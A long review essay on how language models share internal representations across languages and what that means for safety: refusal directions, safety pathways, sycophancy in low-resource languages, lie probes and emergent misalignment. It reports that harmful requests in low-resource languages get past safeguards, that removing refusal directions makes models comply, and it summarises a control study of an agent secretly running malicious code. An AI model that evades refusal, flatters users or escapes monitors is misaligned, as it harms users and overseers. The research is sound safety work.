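The baseline does not rule out every other explanation. A translation keeps the original's numbers and, between English and French, most of its names. A feature for "1789" or "Paris" would therefore count as shared between translations but rarely be active on an unrelated paragraph. This is less of a problem for Chinese, where names change script, so the Chinese comparisons are more persuasive. The measure also gives the same weight to a feature that is strongly active throughout a paragraph and one that is barely active on a single token.

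Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the shared fraction grows with scale, but two models are weak evidence for a trend. Each model also needs its own CLT, and a difference in quality between the CLTs could change the measured overlap. In the study of grammar in fifteen languages, the larger models did not share less than the smaller ones, which fits the claim but does not establish it.

### Why English comes out by default

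Shared features affect the model's choice of words differently across languages. In the antonym graphs, the multilingual "say large" features often promote the English words "large" and "big" directly, and more strongly than words in other languages. To output "grand" or "大", the model relies more on additional features that promote specific words in specific languages.

The features for an English quotation mark have little direct effect on the English answer. Instead, they suppress other features that promote equivalents of "large" in other languages and suppress "large" itself. One quotation mark feature most strongly suppresses a feature that favours words for "large" in Romance languages. English text thus seems to lead to an English answer mainly by suppressing features that work against it, while French text has to promote French words.

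This could explain much of what the logit lens decodes, because the lens picks up whichever words the active features promote directly. If the feature for a concept is more strongly connected to the English word, the lens will decode "flower" on the way to "花" even though the model hasn't translated anything. This explanation also fits the concept-space account of Wendler and colleagues. However, Lindsey and colleagues traced circuits in Claude, not Llama-2, so it remains an inference for the models on which the pivot dispute began.

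### Five languages in controlled proportions

Outsiders do not know what mixture of languages Claude 3.5 Haiku was trained on, so they cannot say what made English its default. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, by Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, controls the mixture by training models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 90%, 70%, 50% or 20% of each model's training text, and the other four languages split the rest equally.

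The researchers trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on each mixture of web text. They also trained four smaller models, with 4 layers and about 68 million parameters, on translated children's stories. For comparison, they included a Llama model with a billion parameters.

The comparison between languages is fairer here than in most SAE studies for two reasons. The researchers trained the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, on equal amounts of text in each language. They also trained the CLTs on activations drawn evenly from all five languages, so a feature specific to Arabic had as good a chance of entering the dictionary as one specific to English.

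To measure how multilingual a feature is, they divided text into sequences of 16 tokens and counted the sequences in each language where the feature was active at least once. If p_l is language l's share of that count, the score is the same entropy that Andrylie and colleagues computed from shares based on tokens:

H = −Σ p_l ln p_l

With five languages, the highest possible score is ln 5, or about 1.61, and dividing by it gives a scale from 0 to 1.

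Suppose a feature's active sequences are 40% English, 30% French, and 10% each German, Arabic and Chinese. Then

H = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 1.42

and 1.42/1.61 ≈ 0.88. A feature active in only one language scores 0, and one spread evenly over all five scores 1. A score of 0.88 may sound close to language-neutral, but this feature is active four times as often in English as in Arabic.

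The score also ignores activation strength, so a feature that activates strongly on English and faintly on Arabic can look evenly shared. This seems to have distorted the score in the Llama model, where it jumped in the last layer. The researchers attribute the jump to features with very small activations, which barely affect the reconstruction but strongly affect the score.

In all four 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The paper calls this curve "U-shaped", but it is an inverted U. The shape was much the same whether English made up 90% of the text or 20%. The researchers weighted each feature in the average by how often it was active, so rarely active features had little influence on the curve.

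They then trained another model on equal parts French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. Its curve had the same shape, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. This is strong evidence that models don't need English, or any dominant language, to develop shared middle layers. It does not show that the shared layers are neutral when one language dominates.

The researchers tested for a bias towards English in the models that had learned it. They took the features that contributed to a correct answer and compared the directions these features write with the output rows for the correct word and its English equivalent. Averaged over languages, the features aligned about equally well with both. Lindsey and colleagues, by contrast, found that Claude's shared features are biased towards English words. The results may differ because of the models' sizes or training, or because averaging over layers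 and languages can hide a bias in a few important features.

The 4-layer models showed no rise and fall, with similar scores across all layers. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the pattern emerges only in models above a certain size. With only four layers, a model has little room for separate stages of reading, processing concepts and writing. But these models also had fewer parameters and learned from simple stories instead of web pages, so we can't tell from this experiment whether depth was the cause.

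In the graphs, the middle layers used clusters of features common to several languages when the next word carried meaning, as in a list of seasons or weekdays. When the next word was grammatical, such as "of" after "It was a piece", the circuits were mostly specific to one language. This agrees with the split Schut and colleagues found between the two kinds of words.

The revised paper reports that 77% to 84% of the features specific to a non-English language are also specific to English. But it counts a feature as specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are in that language. A feature could be specific to two languages only if those sequences were split exactly in half between them, so there should be almost no overlap. These percentages are unusable because the paper must describe either the definition or the calculation incorrectly.

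The terms also changed between versions. The abstract of the 2025 version claimed "strong evidence for pivot language representations", while the February 2026 revision, which includes the model without English, uses the term "shared multilingual space". The new term is an improvement because "pivot language" referred to the common representation itself, not to a translation into English. Even the first version argued against the view that models think in English, but a reader who knew only its abstract could easily have thought the paper supported that view.

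### Choosing the output language

If the middle layers are largely shared across languages, a later part of the network must make the answer come out in German. Harrasse and colleagues found a few features in the last layers that were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. In the graphs, the activity of these features traces back to early-layer features and to the tokens themselves, so language information seems to pass through the network alongside the concept.

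The researchers switched off these late features for the original language and added the ones for another, using the activations from a translated prompt. This moved the correct word in the new language substantially higher in the model's ranking, but to make it the top answer, they usually had to change other features too or try several intervention strengths. These features therefore influence the output language but do not control it alone.

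Qian and Scherrer had less success when they changed language features in Gemma, but the two studies measured different things. A word can rise far in the ranking without the model ever writing it. The small models also had five languages to choose from, whereas Gemma handles many more.

English, the dominant language in the training mixture, had fewer of these frequently active features than the other languages did. Harrasse and colleagues, like Anthropic's researchers, interpret this as a sign that English is the model's default language. The SAE study of Llama 3.2 found a similar asymmetry, but Harrasse and colleagues trained their CLTs on balanced data, so their finding is better evidence that the asymmetry comes from the model and not from the CLTs' training data.

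### Why the models fail in Arabic

The models did worse outside English, even though shared middle layers should help a model answer equally well in every language. To find out why, Harrasse and colleagues traced two simple tasks. One prompt asked for the opposite of "men", and the other asked what football, cycling and baseball have in common.

The antonym graphs contain two competing circuits. One uses a cluster of features for men and women and leads to "women", while the other copies "men" from the prompt. In the model trained on 90% English, the men-and-women cluster was missing from the Arabic graph, and the model got the answer wrong. In the model trained on 50% English, the cluster appeared in the Arabic graph too. Where the model failed, the researchers could correct its answer by strengthening the men-and-women cluster and weakening the copying cluster.

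This shows that the later layers can produce the right Arabic word when they receive the right signal, but it is weaker evidence that the missing cluster caused the failure. The researchers searched for a combination that worked, trying strengths from 1 to 30 for one cluster and from −30 to −1 for the other. Pushing a model hard towards women and away from men will probably make it write "women" whatever had originally gone wrong. A stricter test would add the cluster at its natural strength, as measured in a language where the model succeeds.

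The sports question failed only in Arabic, even in the model trained on equal shares of all five languages, so a lack of training text can't be the whole explanation. Harrasse and colleagues attribute the failure to tokenisation. Although the tokeniser had seen equal amounts of each language, it split Arabic words into 1.97 tokens on average and English words into 1.53. More importantly, the Arabic pieces rarely matched meaningful parts of words. English "reading" became "read" and "ing", while the Arabic word for "inspect" ("tafaqad") became "taf" and "qad", neither of which means anything by itself. By the researchers' count, 89% of the Arabic fragments carried no meaning, compared with 58% of the English ones.

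The first layers, up to about layer 3, have to reassemble split words before the model can use their meaning. Claude 3.5 Haiku does something similar on a small scale when its early features combine the pieces of the French word "contraire" into a shared feature. In the small models, this reassembly seems to weaken the signal that reaches the middle layers. The more a language's words were split, the less strongly its tokens activated the features needed for the answer (correlation −0.82). Strengthening the "say sports" cluster in Arabic again produced the right answer.

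The correlation is high, but five languages provide few independent cases, and Arabic differs from the others in script, grammar and word formation as well as tokenisation. The researchers also used only one tokeniser. Training the same model with a tokeniser that follows the structure of Arabic words would test the explanation directly.

They conclude that gaps between languages come less from missing circuits than from tokenisation and weak activation. This fits the balanced model better than the one trained on 90% English, which lacked a whole cluster. A developer would need different remedies for missing clusters and tokenisation problems, since more Arabic text could supply a missing cluster but would not by itself fix how words are split.

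### Prompts that fail, attention and other models

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published successes as "existence proofs", evidence that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, and say the selection is certainly biased by the limits of their tools. If language-specific mechanisms are harder to trace than a few shared features, the prompts that depend on those mechanisms will be among the three-quarters that gave no such insight.

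The method's largest gap is attention. It takes the attention patterns from the original run without explaining them, so it shows what information moved from one token to another but not why. This gap affects a central step in the antonym circuit, where the antonym features appear to influence the answer by changing where the model attends. Lindsey and colleagues give the link between "antonym" and "large" as an example of what their analysis cannot capture. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a way to explain attention patterns through features and add them to the graphs.

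*The Same But Different* also studied attention heads directly, in English and Chinese, and *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) extends the approach to subject-verb agreement in 29 languages and five families of models. The heads involved were much more alike among languages whose verbs visibly agree with their subjects than in comparisons with languages whose verbs do not change. Many of the heads also attended to similar things in different languages. The study concludes that the circuitry is partly shared, and that sharing depends on whether two languages carry out the same grammatical operation. This sharing is more limited than the antonym graphs suggest, as one might expect if grammar varies between languages more than the concept of "small" does.

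The strongest evidence about a large model comes from one company, Anthropic, studying its own Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic has not released the model's weights, so outsiders cannot repeat the three swaps, but they can apply the method to open models using the library described in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025). Once the transcoders exist, computing a graph takes from a few seconds for the smallest Qwen-3 model to a minute or two for one with 14 billion parameters, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). Researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and other groups have published replications and extensions of the general method on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and graphs.

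Training the transcoders takes the most compute. Harrasse and colleagues needed thousands of GPU hours for their models and CLTs together, and memory limits forced them to use a much smaller dictionary for the Llama model. Their largest model has a billion parameters, and they caution that their findings may not carry over to models with more than 10 billion.

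## Whether safety behaviour is shared across languages

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests mostly with English examples, then release them to people who write in dozens of languages. How well this training protects those people should depend on how much of the model's internal processing their languages share with English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that the training carried over poorly in 2023, when harmful requests got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones.

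For alignment researchers, this is part of the wider question of whether a trained behaviour will hold in situations the training left out. Testing outputs can only show that a model complied with a harmful request in Zulu. Patching and ablation can help show why, which matters because a model that never learned to refuse in Zulu needs a different fix from one that has a refusal mechanism but doesn't activate it.

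### Training against toxic text in English

In an encouraging early result, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) reduced models' toxic output in 17 languages by training them only on English data (*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*). This was unexpected, as Yong and Bach knew from co-writing the GPT-4 study. The training used 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation, and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model's parameters to make the preferred continuation in each pair more probable relative to the other.

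The researchers gave each model prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, had it write 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, and scored the results with an automatic classifier. In mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It fell from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 and from 56.8% to 23.2% in Aya-23. These larger models probably improved less because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters.

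To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked at single neurons in mGPT. Leaving out some details, an MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = Σ σ(k_j · x) v_j

Each neuron j has a key vector k_j, which determines what activates it, and a value vector v_j, which it adds to the residual stream when active. The function σ turns the match between k_j and the state x into an activation. A neuron can therefore be multilingual in two ways. Its key may respond to hostile text in many languages, and its value may promote related words in many languages.

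The researchers trained a probe to recognise toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors closest to the probe's direction. Of these, 36 were active while mGPT continued toxic English prompts. Some of the 36 promoted words on the same subject in several languages at once, such as "propaganda" in English and the beginning of the Russian word for it.

Lowering the activation of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608, cut the average toxicity score across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. After the English training, the same neurons were less active on toxic prompts in all 17 languages. DPO therefore seems to have worked by reducing the activity of neurons that the languages share. However, the main experiment compares the edited model only with the unedited one, so it does not show how much suppressing 36 other neurons would have lowered the score.

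The effect varied by language. To see why, the researchers took toxic sentences in each language and checked how often the closest English state belonged to the sentence's translation. The better a language did on this test, the more its toxicity fell after English training (correlation 0.73). Toxicity fell most in Romance and Germanic languages and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. These four also had the least training text of the 17, so the correlation cannot separate a language's alignment with English from how well mGPT had learned the language. The training also made the models' text somewhat less fluent and, in most cases, less varied.

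Li and colleagues could not test low-resource languages because their toxicity classifier did not cover them. They also did not explain why training against toxic text should transfer across languages when training to refuse requests had not. One plausible reason is that suppressing the neurons that promote insults is enough to stop a model from producing them, but to refuse a request for help with a crime, the model must first recognise that the request is harmful, whatever language it is in.

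### A refusal direction that languages share

Earlier research on English found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether the model refuses a request. The direction is the difference between the model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, asked whether the same direction controls refusal in other languages. They used Google Translate to translate English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Polish, Thai and Yoruba, and tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families.

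First they measured how often three unmodified models complied with 572 harmful requests in each of 14 languages. The table gives the percentages for six of them.

| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6 | 13.5 | 14.9 | 21.0 | 23.4 | 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 7.9 | 56.6 |

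When the researchers removed the English direction from the models' internal states, compliance rose substantially in every language. Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect, and the models then complied with about 90% or more of harmful requests in the languages where they had previously refused reliably. Adding the English direction to Gemma's states reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

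The removal result is more informative. A strong enough push towards refusing might make a model refuse in any language, even if it doesn't normally use that direction there. But if removing a direction computed from English stops a model from refusing in Thai, its Thai refusals must have depended on something close to that direction. The directions for different languages were also nearly parallel, which would be unlikely if each language had its own refusal mechanism.

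Refusal still fails in Korean and Yoruba, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to an earlier step, the separation of harmful requests from harmless ones. In English, a model's states on the two kinds of request form clearly separate groups, but in other languages the groups lie closer together. The researchers measured this with the silhouette score, which is high when points are close to their own group and far from the other. In Llama, the score was 0.50 for English and between 0.22 and 0.24 for German, Chinese and Thai. The harmful requests that the models failed to refuse had states between the two groups. Shifting these states towards those of refused requests made the models refuse nearly all of the requests they had missed.

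The silhouette scores don't support this explanation as well as Wang and colleagues suggest. Llama's score for Yoruba was 0.32, higher than for German, yet the model complied with 82.9% of the harmful Yoruba requests and 3.5% of the German ones. Qwen shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues say the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group that is still poorly separated from the harmless ones. That may be right, but then the score cannot predict where refusal will fail. The shifting experiment is better evidence that the models can refuse these requests but their internal states fall short of what triggers refusal.

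Each language's direction also describes only the cases where refusal works, because before computing it the researchers discarded the harmful requests that the model was more likely to answer than refuse. This makes sense for studying refusal, but it means the word "universal" in the title applies to languages in which the model already refuses fairly reliably. The researchers also warn that their results may not extend to languages with very little training text.

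### Shared pathways and what strengthening them does

In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) looked for the components behind refusal and used them for training. They studied Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in English and nine other languages, including Korean, Bengali, Swahili and Nepali. In each language they identified neurons that mattered for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary answers. They linked two of these neurons in neighbouring layers if the pair tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing the first changed the second. They call these links safety pathways, and they call the links a language has in common with English its shared pathways.

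To test whether the shared pathways matter, they replaced the activation of each neuron in them with its average on harmless requests. They also did this for an equal number of randomly chosen pathways, a control that the toxicity study's main experiment lacked. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that received a harmful answer, averaged over languages on two multilingual test sets.

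| Model and test set | Unmodified | Random pathways replaced | Shared pathways replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench-x | 31.4 | 31.2 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, AdvBench-x | 32.5 | 32.3 | 91.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 43.9 | 44.1 | 79.0 |

The random pathways made almost no difference, so the result is not a side effect of disturbing the model. The models must also have stayed fairly coherent, since gibberish would not count as a harmful answer. Oddly, replacing all of a language's safety pathways in Qwen3 had a smaller effect (82.7% and 77.4% on the two test sets) than replacing only the shared ones, which are a small part of the full set. The full set may include neurons that work against refusal, in which case "safety pathway" is too simple a label for it.

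Miao and colleagues then trained only the parameters tied to the pathways, less than 1% of each model, with English as the reference language. In Gemma, the share of harmful answers across five languages fell from 3.8% to 0.2% on the first test set and from 12.3% to 2.3% on the second. The largest gap, for Bengali on the second set, narrowed from 20.3% to 4.1%. Ordinary DPO reduced the overall shares only to 2.9% and 11.5%. An earlier method that trained shared safety neurons without the links between them reduced them to 1.0% and 3.3%, so most of the gain seems to come from choosing the right neurons. All five languages were used to find the pathways, so these figures don't show whether the gain would extend to languages that weren't.

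Other researchers have found similar remedies. According to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, Liang and others found that a sparse subset of a model's weights carries its safety behaviour. Without further training, they edited the weights to map harmful requests in low-resource languages to the region where the model already refuses. Shin and Hwang transplanted safety-critical layers from a model aligned in a high-resource language into one specialised for a low-resource language. Both teams report better safety with little loss of general ability. These repairs would be unlikely to work if the low-resource language had no usable connection to the existing safeguards.

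### Safety features that also carry the language

Upadhyaya and Sikdar (*When Safety Speaks a Language*, 2026) give a reason to expect side effects from this kind of repair. They trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and used existing ones for Gemma-2-9B. They asked the models ethically doubtful questions about technology in eight languages and had other language models judge whether each answer was harmful. For each layer and language, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer, the five that best predicted a harmless one and the five that best identified the language.

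Then they asked whether the safety features and the language features point the same way. For each feature in one set they found the most similar direction in the other set, measured by cosine, and averaged the results:

entanglement(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(d_a, d_b)

The sum runs over the features a in A, the maximum over the features b in B, and d is a feature's direction. A score near 1 means that changing the safety features also pushes the model along its language features. In the late layers, where the safety features predicted the answer best, the average score between harm features and language features was 0.30 in Llama, 0.34 in Qwen, and only about 0.08 to 0.13 in Gemma.

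This difference affected the results of switching off five harm features while the models answered Hindi questions. Harmful answers fell in all three models, but Llama and Qwen, whose entanglement scores at the chosen layers were above 0.5, also stopped writing consistently in Hindi and became less fluent. Gemma, with a score of 0.04, kept to Hindi.

Another experiment replaced Vietnamese safety features with Chinese ones. Llama, where the two sets had little similarity (0.03), kept writing Vietnamese. In Qwen, where they were very similar (0.81), the share of lines in Vietnamese dropped by 61 percentage points. Choosing features orthogonal to the language features preserved the Vietnamese, but harmful answers then fell by 12.4% instead of 20.4%. Depending on the model, a developer who repairs safety in one language may therefore have to accept either a weaker repair or some damage to the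 model's ability to write that language.

The Vietnamese experiment also casts doubt on the labels. The researchers removed features that predict harmless answers and put in Chinese features that predict harmful ones. This should have made harmful answers more common, but they became slightly rarer in all three models. Some of these features may predict harmful answers without causing them, much as most of the recurring translation features in Gemma had no consistent effect on translation.

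Upadhyaya and Sikdar also compared safety features between languages. Sharing rose sharply in the middle layers, but the features predicted the model's answer best in the late layers. In the late layers of all three models, English shared the least with other languages. In Llama, its overlap with any other language, measured as the shared fraction of the two sets, was at most 0.03.

That seems to conflict with the finding that a direction computed from English controls refusal across languages. The conflict may arise partly because the two studies measured different things. The refusal direction separates harmful from harmless *requests* and averages over everything in the model's state, whereas the features predict harmful or harmless *answers*, and only the top five count. Two languages can have nearly parallel average directions and still differ in their top five features. The feature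 study describes its choice of five as a coarse approximation.

### Four African languages

The most pessimistic evidence comes from *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026), which covers Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and uses better data than most studies. Native speakers corrected machine translations of a set of harmful English questions that a model should not answer. They then wrote a second, localised version of each question, worded as people in their community would ask it, with local idioms and settings.

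They computed the English refusal direction r_en and, for each language ℓ, the matching difference r_ℓ between the average states on harmful and safe requests. The share of the English signal that survives in the other language is

retained = (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en) × 100%

A language scores 100% if its harmful requests shift the model's activations exactly as English ones do, zero if the shift is at right angles to the English refusal direction, and below zero if the shift is away from that direction. The table gives the scores at layer 16, with the translated version first and the localised version second.

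| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 3.7% / 2.4% | 5.8% / 4.9% | 8.6% / 6.6% |
| Hausa | −0.6% / −2.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | 1.0% / −2.2% |
| Amharic | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.6% | −1.2% / 0.5% |
| Swahili | −7.4% / −7.7% | 27.3% / 27.7% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

Apart from Swahili in Llama, no combination retains 10% of the English signal, and half the scores are negative. Oppong and colleagues conclude that current multilingual safety alignment is superficial. They present the result as a failure that appears when harm takes a local form, but their figures suggest that the main obstacle in these tests was the language rather than the local wording. The localised requests did worse than the translated ones in 10 of 12 cases, but never by more than about three points, and the translated requests had already lost nearly all of the signal. In the one case with much signal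 to lose, Swahili in Llama, localisation made no real difference.

The researchers also argue that the models understand the requests but fail to pass them on to their safety mechanisms. Their evidence is that the translated and localised versions produced very similar differences (cosines of 0.95 to 0.996). But both differences were calculated by subtracting the same average over safe requests in that language, so they could be similar because both sets of harmful requests differ from the safe set in length, topic or style. A model that understood little Twi could produce the same result. A comprehension test in each language would help to settle this.

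The experiment's main limitation is that it includes no interventions or generated answers. It shows that harmful requests in these languages do not move the models along the English refusal direction, but not how often the models refuse or whether strengthening that direction would affect their answers.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from the languages chosen. Of the 14 languages in the refusal-direction study, only Yoruba is reached about as poorly by safety training as Twi or Hausa, and the study's results were weakest in Yoruba. The toxicity study included no low-resource languages. The pathway study and the African one both include Swahili, and Llama is the only model that both tested on it. Their results for Llama in Swahili are compatible. Llama retains 27% of the English signal in Swahili, which is more than in any of the other three languages but still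 low, and it gave harmful answers to 48.6% of the Swahili requests in one test set, compared with 1.5% of the English ones.

The choice of requests matters as much as the choice of languages. Wang and colleagues kept only requests that a model tended to refuse, so they tested whether its refusals in Thai work like its refusals in English. Oppong and colleagues describe no such filter, so they tested whether a harmful request in Hausa pushes the model towards refusal at all. For the same model, the answer can be yes to the first question and no to the second if it has one refusal mechanism that harmful requests in many languages rarely activate.

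The Yoruba results support this reading. Gemma complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba requests by default. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, and adding it halved the default rate, so Gemma's refusals in Yoruba depended on the shared direction. The pathway study supports it too, since languages that shared more pathways with English were safer to begin with and lost more safety when those pathways were disabled. Similarly, in the small models that Harrasse and colleagues studied, the circuit for an answer was sometimes present but only weakly active in Arabic.

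Translated data probably makes models look safer than they are, because a translated request keeps the English framing of the harm. The scores compared in the African study are too close to the minimum to show how large this effect is. Research on safety filters offers indirect evidence. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* reports that CultureGuard, a filter trained on culturally specific examples in nine languages, did better on non-English tests than filters trained on translated English data. LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore, performed worse when its developers added naively translated training data.

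The last difference is in method. The most optimistic claims rest on interventions, while the most pessimistic study only compares directions. A low score on such a comparison may miss an influence that runs through other directions. A useful experiment would repeat the intervention on the refusal direction in Hausa and Twi with the localised requests. If strengthening the English direction made a model refuse harmful requests in those languages without refusing harmless ones, developers would need to connect the languages to the existing mechanism; otherwise, they would need to build one.

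All three studies from August 2026 used open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Much larger models might share more of their safety behaviour across languages, as Lindsey and colleagues suggest for features in general, but none of these studies tested this.

### Honesty across languages

Refusal is the best-studied safety behaviour, but studying it reveals little about whether a model is honest. Researchers hope to detect lying with probes, and a probe that worked only in English would be of limited use. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies perfectly separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German (an AUC of 1.0, where 0.5 is guessing). The result held with prompts of matched length.

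A perfect score in every language usually means the test was easy. All four are also widely used languages with plenty of training text, and the refusal direction also transfers between languages like these. A probe that generalises across languages can still fail on a different kind of lie. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that truth probes carried over between most subject areas but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model says what the user wants to hear. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) found that probes aimed at particular kinds of deception often did best on the kind they were built for, though unevenly, and all its experiments were in English. None of these studies varied both the language and the kind of lie to test whether a probe for one kind of lie in English catches the same kind in Swahili.

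Tests of model outputs are mildly reassuring about truthfulness across languages. *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) tested twelve open models on TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthful answers, in English and in professional translations into Basque, Catalan, Galician and Spanish. The models did best in English and worst in Basque, but the gaps were smaller than the researchers had expected. Across languages, the models did better on general knowledge questions than on those that depend on a place or time.

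### Sycophancy in 38 languages

Sycophancy shows a much larger gap. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, tested six models on prompts in 38 languages and 33 subjects, about 1.1 million cases in all. The models did not write anything. For each prompt x the researchers prepared two replies, one that agrees with the user and one that disagrees or refuses, and computed the average log-probability that the model gave to each reply's N tokens:

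S(x, y) = (1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

A model counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. Of the 38 languages, 19 had plenty of data, 14 had less and 5 (including Khmer, Lao and Burmese) hardly appear in instruction training. Every model was more sycophantic in those 5 languages than in the 19 with plenty of data, by 11.1 percentage points for Llama 3.1 and 36.4 for Sarvam-M.

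Model-specific training affected the results. Sarvam-M and Gemma 3, whose developers targeted particular non-English languages, showed almost no gap between the first two groups but did much worse in the third. The gap was no smaller on safety-critical topics. Qwen 2.5 was 18.2 points more sycophantic in the third group on neutral topics and 19.8 points more on safety-critical ones. If training had taught the models to be especially careful about illegal activities and that caution had transferred, the gap on safety-critical topics should have been smaller.

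The forced choice avoids the problem that models write badly in rare languages, but a model that barely reads Lao still has to prefer one of the two replies. It may prefer the one with more familiar wording without understanding that the reply agrees with anything. The averaging may add to this, because the models break rare scripts into many small tokens, and the later fragments of a word are often easy to predict. Two volunteers per language checked the translations, so translation errors are a less likely cause. The models' preferences change in these languages, but part of the change may come from incomprehension rather than sycophancy. The study did not examine the models' internals, so it cannot separate the two.

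Safety behaviour can fail to carry over from English even to languages with plenty of training text. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) ran simulations with groups of AI agents in 16 languages and identified eight in which safety shown in English did not carry over, including French, Japanese, Chinese and Dutch. This evidence is also behavioural, and it comes from agents interacting with one another, where small differences in phrasing between languages can build up over a conversation.

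### Narrow fine-tuning

Representations shared across languages should transmit bad behaviour as readily as good. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad advice in one field, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Cross-Lingual Emergent Misalignment* tests whether this effect also crosses languages by fine-tuning Tiny Aya, a multilingual model family with 3.35 billion parameters, on harmful English text and testing it in eight languages of different types. According to the paper's subtitle, shared multilingual circuits can propagate safety failures.

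Any such result faces the same difficulties as other research on emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly misaligned and realigned models and found that both effects depended heavily on superficial properties of the training data. The apparently quick return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for response length. Internal changes that earlier work had treated as signatures of misalignment also did not consistently match the models' behaviour. Response length is an especially difficult confound across languages, because the same answer can take far more tokens in Hindi or Amharic than in English.

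*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* cites Upadhayay and Behzadan, who found that fine-tuning an aligned model on a new language can weaken its safety behaviour, even when the text is benign. Teams that adapt open models to African languages do this kind of training, so they would need to retest refusals afterwards, in both the new language and English.

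## What the work teaches, and what alignment programmes ask for

The studies of refusal used much the same techniques as the studies of "small" and "petit", so someone who has used these techniques to answer a question about languages has already practised part of an alignment researcher's job. How much this helps them enter the field depends on what their project left out and on what the people who select new alignment researchers want.

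### Skills that carry over

Much of the training in multilingual research is learning to build fair comparisons. Translating a prompt changes the script, the number of tokens and how much similar text the model was trained on, so researchers learn to check which of these produced a result. Safety research has the same problem, as Rao and colleagues found with response length.

Patching also teaches researchers to check what a change does when it carries the wrong content. Qian and Scherrer used a state from an unrelated sentence as this kind of control in a study of translation, and Miao and colleagues used randomly chosen pathways in the same way in a study of refusal.

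Cross-lingual work also gives reason for caution about probes. Jin and Harrasse's 2026 talk, *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, presented an experiment tracing the features that feed a probe for some concept and, separately, those that feed the model's next word. Switching off the features that fed only the probe made its score collapse but almost never changed the next word. Switching off those that fed only the next word changed the word every time and left the probe's score unchanged. A monitor could therefore detect a concept accurately through features that play no part in what the model writes next. Cross-lingual researchers meet the same difficulty when a feature that responds cleanly to Swedish fails to change the output language.

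Some projects also compare a model before and after training. Jin and Harrasse fine-tuned one of their small models on a language it handled badly, then continued training its cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the fine-tuned model's activations to see which features had changed. After training on Arabic, the first layer's features stayed largely the same. The last layer changed most, and its most altered features raised the probability of words in the target language. Training on German also altered some Arabic features.

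Auditors use comparisons like this to find out how fine-tuning has changed a model. MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, lists *Diff Mining* (2026) among its fellows' research. The method compares a fine-tuned model's word scores with the original's. It found more than a third of the biases researchers had planted, without searching for any particular bias.

### Skills the work leaves out

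Most cross-lingual experiments examine only a model's next word or a short translation. Other work by MATS fellows involves much longer chains of behaviour. *Ctrl-Z* tested whether safeguards would stop an AI agent from secretly downloading and running malicious code while it carried out 257 multi-step system administration tasks. The best safeguard, which made the agent redo suspicious steps, cut successful attacks from 58% to 7% and reduced usefulness by 5%. Running such a study takes experience with software agents and with attackers who adapt, which researchers don't get from a patching experiment on "fleur".

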